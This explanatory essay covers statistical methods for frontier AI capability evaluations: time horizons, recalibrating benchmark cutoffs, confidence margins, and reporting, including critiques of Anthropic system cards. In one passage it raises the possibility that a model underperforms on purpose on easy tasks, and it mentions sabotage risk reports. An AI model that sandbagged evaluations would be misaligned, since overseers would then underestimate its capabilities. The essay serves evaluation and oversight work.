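An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by measuring difficulty in hours of human work. METR has people with relevant expertise do the tasks and records how long they take. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then runs each AI model about eight times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the same form as the Rasch curve with a slope, but the difficulties come from human completion times instead of other models' results.

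The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and also reports an 80% horizon. A cutoff can use the same unit, for example "50% success on tasks that take an expert four hours". Removing some tasks doesn't change how long the others take, so the cutoff needs no conversion.

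To restate the 70% cutoff in this way, suppose that the easy tasks in the running example take a person 15 minutes, the medium ones 2 hours and the hard ones 16 hours. Each step multiplies the time by eight and adds 2 to the difficulty, so

50% horizon = 2 hours × 8^(ability / 2)

An ability of 0.61 gives a horizon of 3.8 hours. The evaluator could drop the easy tasks, fit the curve to the remaining 100 and compare the new horizon with 3.8 hours. Keeping the 70% pass rate on those 100 tasks would instead require a horizon of 13.4 hours, which is nearly two doublings longer. If the original cutoff was a claim about reliable work, the 80% horizon is the better unit, and it is only 54 minutes for a model at the cutoff.

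METR has roughly tested whether such a scale still works when the tasks change. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a new set of tasks and new testing software. The new estimates were generally within the margins of error of the old ones. This is encouraging, but wide margins make such agreement more likely. METR also didn't re-estimate the horizons of 19 older models, in some cases because they were no longer available.

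The scale stays accurate if the evaluator drops tasks because they are short, but not if the filter selects tasks based on earlier models' failures. In the earlier example with difficulties of -1 and 1, a model with an ability of 0 scored 50% on all the tasks but 27% on the harder half. If those tasks all take 2 hours, the model's horizon is 2 hours. If the evaluator keeps only the harder half, and the filter has the same effect on tasks of all other lengths, the measured horizon drops to about 42 minutes, although the model hasn't changed. A mid-range filter can cause the same kind of error.

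Horizons also become unreliable when a model can do nearly everything in the set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that range. If a benchmark has only five tasks that long, each one changes their pass rate by 20 percentage points, and the curve above 16 hours depends mainly on its assumed shape.

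Converting a high pass rate into hours is even riskier. In the running example, the SWE-bench Verified scores of Claude Opus 4.6 (80.8%) and Claude Mythos Preview (93.9%) would correspond to horizons of about 10 and 56 hours, so a rise of 13 points multiplies the horizon by more than five. The 56-hour horizon is also more than three times as long as the longest task in the set.

Faulty tasks make this much worse. Suppose that 5% of the tasks, spread evenly over the three groups, reject every correct answer. The highest possible score is then 95%, and the evaluator should divide each score by 0.95 before converting it:

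| Score | Horizon if all tasks are valid | Horizon if 5% reject every correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.8 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 94% | 57 hours | about 410 hours |

The faults shift the horizon by about a third at a 70% pass rate, but multiply it by seven at 94%. Nobody knows the true ceiling of SWE-bench Verified, since models have passed many of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered broken. A pass rate on it can still show that a model is well above a cutoff of a few hours, but not whether the model is above or below a cutoff of 100 hours.

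### Setting a new cutoff by expert judgement

Sometimes no conversion is defensible, for example because there are no reference models with results for each task, or because the remaining tasks measure a different ability from the original set. The evaluator then has to choose a new cutoff based on the wording of the capability threshold, as the people who set the old one presumably did. Professional examiners have formal methods for this, because licensing boards must decide what score shows that someone is just competent enough to practise.

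In the Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who only just meets the standard. For each question, every expert estimates the chance that this borderline candidate would answer correctly. The average of these estimates is the cutoff. For an AI benchmark, the borderline candidate could be a system that is only just able to replace a research engineer.

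Suppose a panel rates the 100 medium and hard tasks, and its estimates average 70% for the medium ones and 30% for the hard ones. The new cutoff is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%, or 54%. The panel should also rate a sample of the dropped easy tasks. If its estimate for those is 95%, its cutoff for the full benchmark would have been 74.5%. The panel therefore has a more capable system in mind than the people who set the original 70% cutoff, and using 54% to rule out the capability would clear some models that the original cutoff would not have.

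The bookmark method requires fewer judgements. The organisers arrange the tasks from easiest to hardest, and each expert marks the last one that the borderline candidate would have at least a two-thirds chance of passing. Under the Rasch model, a two-thirds chance corresponds to an ability 0.69 above the task's difficulty. If the experts put the bookmark at the end of the medium tasks, which have a difficulty of 0, the borderline ability is 0.69, and the expected score on the medium and hard tasks is 48%. The method still requires task difficulties, so it helps little when the evaluator lacks them. The evaluator can order the tasks by how long they take humans, but also needs a curve linking time to success to turn the bookmark into a pass rate.

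Both methods were designed for people, whose strengths and weaknesses examiners know from experience. AI systems can fail tasks that look easy to an expert and pass ones that look very hard, so an expert's estimate for a borderline system may be far off. The organisers can measure this error by first asking the panel to predict how often an existing model passes each task, without showing them its results. If the panel expects 60% and the model scores 40%, the panel's cutoff is probably too high too. The experts can then see the results and revise their estimates before setting the cutoff. If they still disagree widely, the evaluator should base a rule-out on a cutoff near the low end of their range.

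## Reaching and reporting a verdict

Suppose the evaluator has dropped the 100 easy tasks, recalibrated the cutoff to 47% and run a new model once on the other 100. The model passes 43, which is below the cutoff, but a model with a true pass rate of 47% would pass 43 or fewer about one time in four. The evaluator therefore needs a margin below the cutoff before ruling out the capability.

### The margin around 43 out of 100

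If we treat the tasks as a sample, the standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 100), or about 5 points. For a rule-out, only the risk that the true pass rate is higher matters, so the evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound:

43% + 1.645 × 5 points = 51%

The bound is above 47%, so the evaluator can't rule the capability out. Ruling it out would require 38 passes or fewer, because the bound would be 46% with 38 passes and 47.02% with 39.

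This formula comes from the central limit theorem, which works well for large samples. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated results with known true pass rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead.

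The Wilson method calculates the standard error at the cutoff, not at the observed score. For a cutoff c and n tasks, the evaluator can rule the capability out if

pass rate < c - 1.645 × √(c × (1 - c) / n)

For a cutoff of 47%, the limit is 38.8%, which again means 38 passes. For a cutoff of 45%, the Wilson limit is 36 passes, while the simpler formula allows 37. A model exactly at that cutoff would score 37 or fewer passes 6 to 7% of the time, so the simpler formula would clear it too often.

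An evaluator should also check beforehand whether the test can clear the models it should clear. Under the Rasch model, a system that would score 61% on the full benchmark passes about 35% of the medium and hard tasks. It would pass 38 or fewer of them about four times in five. A system with a true pass rate of 43% on those tasks is also below the cutoff, but it would pass 38 or fewer less than one time in five.

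Official guidance covers only part of this problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends such power calculations in *Best Practice* (2026). But the document leaves the interpretation of results out of scope and treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice.

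### Errors that repeated runs leave

Running the same 100 tasks again reduces the margin of error, but how far depends on what the score is supposed to represent. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in *New Report* (2026), which announces its guide to evaluation statistics. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error, which divides the spread of results by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. More runs per question can make the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise.

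The table shows the upper bound for a model that averages 43%, using the Rasch difficulties from the running example and treating the 47% cutoff as exact:

| Runs of the 100 tasks | Upper bound for these tasks | Upper bound for similar work in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| 5 | 46.3% | 47.8% |
| 10 | 45.3% | 47.2% |
| Unlimited | 43.0% | 46.5% |

After five runs, the evaluator could say that the model is below 47% on these tasks, but not on similar work in general. The middle column applies if the cutoff marks an ability and the evaluator converted it for exactly these tasks, and the last column applies if the benchmark stands for a larger body of work. The last column may be too optimistic for real agents, because if a model always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, repeated runs add no information and the bound stays at 51%.

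Tasks can also resemble each other, which makes a score less certain. Suppose the 100 tasks consist of ten from each of ten software projects, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be if the results were independent, which raises the standard error of a single run from 5 points to 6.8. Bowyer and his co-authors found that even the usual correction for such clusters gave unreliable intervals on small benchmarks, and they suggest Bayesian models that include the clusters.

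The cutoff has its own error. The evaluator can estimate it by taking reference models left out of the conversion and comparing their scores on the kept tasks with the scores the conversion predicts. If the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, combining this with the 5 points from a single run gives √(5² + 3²), or 5.8 points, which lowers the limit for a rule-out only from 38 passes to 37. But running the tasks again can't reduce the 3 points. That error alone requires a margin of 4.9 points, so even a model that averaged exactly 43% over unlimited runs would have an upper bound of 47.9% and remain uncleared.

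### Missed capabilities and false alarms

The 95% level is a convention, and the right margin depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Product testers face the same choice when a measurement is imperfect. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) calls the risk of accepting a faulty item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a sound one the producer's risk. Testers can set the acceptance limit to balance the two. For a capability threshold, most of the harm from a missed capability falls on the public, while a false alarm burdens the developer with delays and unnecessary security.

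Let P be the probability that the model is at or above the cutoff. Clearing it makes sense only if

P × cost of a missed capability < (1 - P) × cost of a false alarm

If every pass rate was equally likely before the test, 43 passes out of 100 give a P of about 21%. The evaluator should then clear the model only if a missed capability would cost less than about 3.7 times as much as a false alarm. Other cost ratios give these limits:

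| Cost of a missed capability, compared with a false alarm | Clear the model if P is below | Most passes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 46 |
| 4 times | 20% | 42 |
| 19 times | 5% | 38 |
| 99 times | 1% | 35 |

An evaluator who expected the model to be weak, for example because its predecessor passed only 20 tasks, would calculate a lower P. That expectation is reasonable for a minor update but risky for a much larger model.

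To declare that a model has reached the capability, the developer needs a lower bound above the 47% cutoff, which takes at least 56 passes. Scores from 39 to 55 support neither conclusion, so the developer should decide in advance how to handle them. If the purpose is to rule out the capability, the cautious policy is to treat a model scoring in this range as though it may have the capability.

Uncertainty about the conversion also widens the gap between the two cutoffs. Models A and B give cutoffs of 45% and 52%, so an evaluator would use 45% to rule a capability out and 52% to declare it reached.

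Some developers build in caution in other ways. For its biology tests of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports the highest score among several training snapshots. If six snapshots each had a true pass rate of 43% and attempted the 100 tasks once, the highest score would average about 49%. Using the highest score makes Anthropic less likely to rule out a capability by mistake, but that score would be a poor basis for declaring a capability reached.

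According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in their evaluations. Dropping tasks creates such a gap, so a developer that uses a reduced benchmark has a reason to widen the margin.

### When to run the full benchmark

A score inside the margin is the clearest reason to run the full benchmark. The evaluator already has results for the medium and hard tasks and needs only the 100 easy ones. A model with 43 passes on the medium and hard tasks would need at least 97 passes on the easy ones to reach 70%. But a single run of all 200 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so only a total of about 131 passes or fewer would rule out the capability with 95% confidence. A total closer to 140 passes, the 70% mark, calls for repeated runs.

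Extending a test only after an unwelcome result gives the model two chances to be cleared. If a model at the cutoff has a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared each time, the total risk could approach 10%. The evaluator can keep the total risk within 5% by allowing 2.5% at each stage, and should write this rule down before the first run.

When a new model scores far above the reference models, the conversion has no data in the range the evaluator needs. If the best reference models have an ability of -1, they pass about 18% of the medium and hard tasks. A new model that passes 43% is far outside that range, and the 47% cutoff depends on the Rasch curve being accurate at that level. Running the full benchmark allows a direct comparison with the original 70% cutoff. The evaluator should also check for copied or memorised solutions, since a leak can produce the same jump.

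Unexpected failures on easy tasks are a warning even when the total looks ordinary. Suppose the evaluator kept 20 random easy tasks as a check. A model that passes 43% of the medium and hard tasks should pass about 18 of these easy ones, and under the Rasch model, its chance of passing 13 or fewer is less than 1 in 500. Broken tools or refusals may be to blame, in which case the evaluator should fix the problem and rerun the tasks. If the model is weaker on easy tasks than its other results predict, a full run will show a lower score than the conversion suggests. If it is underperforming on purpose, a full run could be just as misleading, so the evaluator has to investigate the behaviour itself.

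Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.79 on one of the long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. Rate limits on outside databases had left 3.33% of trials without a service that helps with some of the subtasks. If every affected trial had gone from no credit to full credit, the score would have passed 0.80. Anthropic did not consider the 0.01 shortfall meaningful and applied its protections anyway, so the gap did not affect its decision. A developer relying on the cutoff to rule out a capability would have needed to repeat those trials.

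If a model passes most of the kept tasks, they may be too easy for it, or it may have seen the answers. The best tasks to run next depend on which ones the evaluator dropped. If the model passes 90 of the 100 medium and hard tasks, it is well above the recalibrated cutoff. Running the easy tasks would add little information about how far above, so the evaluator needs tasks harder than the ones it kept. But if the evaluator had kept the 160 easy and medium tasks and the model passed 150, its full score could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, and the 40 dropped hard tasks would be the most useful ones to run.

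### What an outsider needs to check the verdict

Two evaluators can start from the same 200 tasks and reach different verdicts because they dropped different ones or converted the cutoff differently. A report on a reduced benchmark should therefore contain:

- the full and reduced task lists, with the version of each task and its grader
- the rule for removing tasks and the date the evaluator adopted it, which shows whether the new model's results could have influenced it
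- the models whose results the evaluator used to filter tasks, since their scores on the remaining tasks are biased
- the scores of older models on both the full and the reduced benchmark
- the original cutoff, what it was meant to show, and the recalibrated cutoff
- the conversion method, its estimated error and the margin used for the verdict

The developer should report results for each task alongside the list. Jiang and colleagues argue that an average can't show whether a higher score reflects greater ability, a benchmark that has become too easy, or leaked answers. It also can't show which items to remove. With task-by-task results for the reference models, an outsider could recalculate the 47%, try another conversion and see whether the verdict changes. If the tasks need to stay private, the developer can publish the results under anonymous task numbers and show the tasks to an outside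 reviewer.

NIST is also preparing general guidance on reporting. The draft it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) has a section on analysing and reporting results.

### The list applied to Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 is a useful test, because the company reports only some of its earlier AI research tasks. This is how its section on those tasks compares with the list:

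| Item | What Anthropic provides |
|---|---|
| Task list and version | Five named tasks; readers must consult earlier system cards to find the missing ones |
| Removal rule and date | Tasks without a maximum score stay, as does one other that still separates recent models; no date |
| Models used to filter | "Recent models", without a list |
| Older models rescored | Scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same five tasks, with a revised procedure for one task |
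| Cutoffs | One or more for each task, mostly in equivalent hours of human work |
| Conversion and error | No conversion, because each task has its own cutoff; no margins of error |

The missing margins of error matter more than the lack of a conversion. Claude Sonnet 5's best speedup on the machine-learning code task was 285-fold, close to the 300-fold cutoff, but a best result depends on how many attempts the model had, and the section doesn't give that number. Anthropic does report margins of error for its tests of harmful requests, such as 96.65% plus or minus 0.15.

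The caption of the results table, which says that all recent models cross the cutoffs on all but one evaluation, also conflicts with the scores. The claim is true of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, which miss only the 90% cutoff on a compiler-writing task. Claude Sonnet 5 misses that cutoff, with 76.1%, and also misses the cutoff on a forecasting task, where its error is 5.80 and the cutoff is below 5.3.

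This does not overturn Anthropic's verdict, because the company did not base it on the cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on all five tasks, and Anthropic had already judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold for automated research. An outsider can check the ranking from the table, but the judgment about Claude Mythos 5 is harder to check because it relies on Anthropic's view of its own rate of progress and of how close the model was to replacing the company's researchers.

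### How much weight a cutoff should bear

The case for fixing cutoffs in advance is that a developer has a commercial interest in finding its model safe to release and, once it has seen the results, can usually find a reason to discount an unfavorable one. A cutoff chosen beforehand makes this harder and lets outsiders see when the developer departs from it.

When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 helps experts plan virology work, it announced two warning thresholds in advance: average scores more than twice those of people with only the internet, or critical errors below 25% of the possible total. The model's users scored 1.97 times as high as the internet-only group and made about 32% of the possible critical errors. Because Anthropic had fixed the thresholds beforehand, readers could see how close the first result was. But a ratio of 1.97 is nearly the same evidence as 2.01, and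 Anthropic called the thresholds highly conservative and said it might revise them.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with that system card's conclusions but criticised its evidence. He thought Claude Opus 4.5 was very likely below the thresholds for automated research and for the more serious biological risks. But he wrote that he would have been much less sure from the system card alone. His confidence depended on the model being a modest step from its predecessors, on METR's time horizons, and on assumptions about how Anthropic had run its tests.

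Greenblatt's most specific objection concerns the survey that Anthropic used after the model had roughly reached its benchmark cutoffs. The survey supported a rule-out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. The first condition would have been met even if 8 of the 18 participants had thought the model could automate the job. Greenblatt argued that if even a quarter of employees believed this, it would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that the model had the ability. None of the 18 participants believed it, which is better evidence than the rule required. Still, if they had been a random sample of a large staff, that result would be compatible with up to 15% of the staff believing it.

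Anthropic argues that its benchmarks contain short, well-defined tasks, while a researcher's job requires weeks of independent work and collaboration. A model can therefore pass the cutoffs without being able to do the job. This is a good reason not to declare the capability reached, but it also means that Anthropic can no longer use the benchmarks to rule the capability out. Greenblatt proposed building tasks that take a person a week or two, improving the survey and bringing in more outside reviewers. He also thought it would be reasonable for a developer to say plainly that it could no longer provide much assurance.

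Official guidance also favours using several kinds of evidence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes automated tests as particularly valuable for screening, alongside periodic human review. A developer can also make borderline judgements less consequential. In the Claude Opus 4.5 document, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, so that it would not have to decide whether a borderline model had crossed the threshold for automated research.

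Cutoffs work best alongside broader evidence, so that the developer uses the cutoff to determine when it must investigate further and bases its conclusion on the other evidence. The developer in the running example could commit in advance to a full run and an outside review if a model passes 39 or more of the 100 tasks. It could also state beforehand what survey result or expert finding would count against clearing the model. The model with 43 passes would then trigger the review, and the developer could not lower its standard of evidence after seeing the score.
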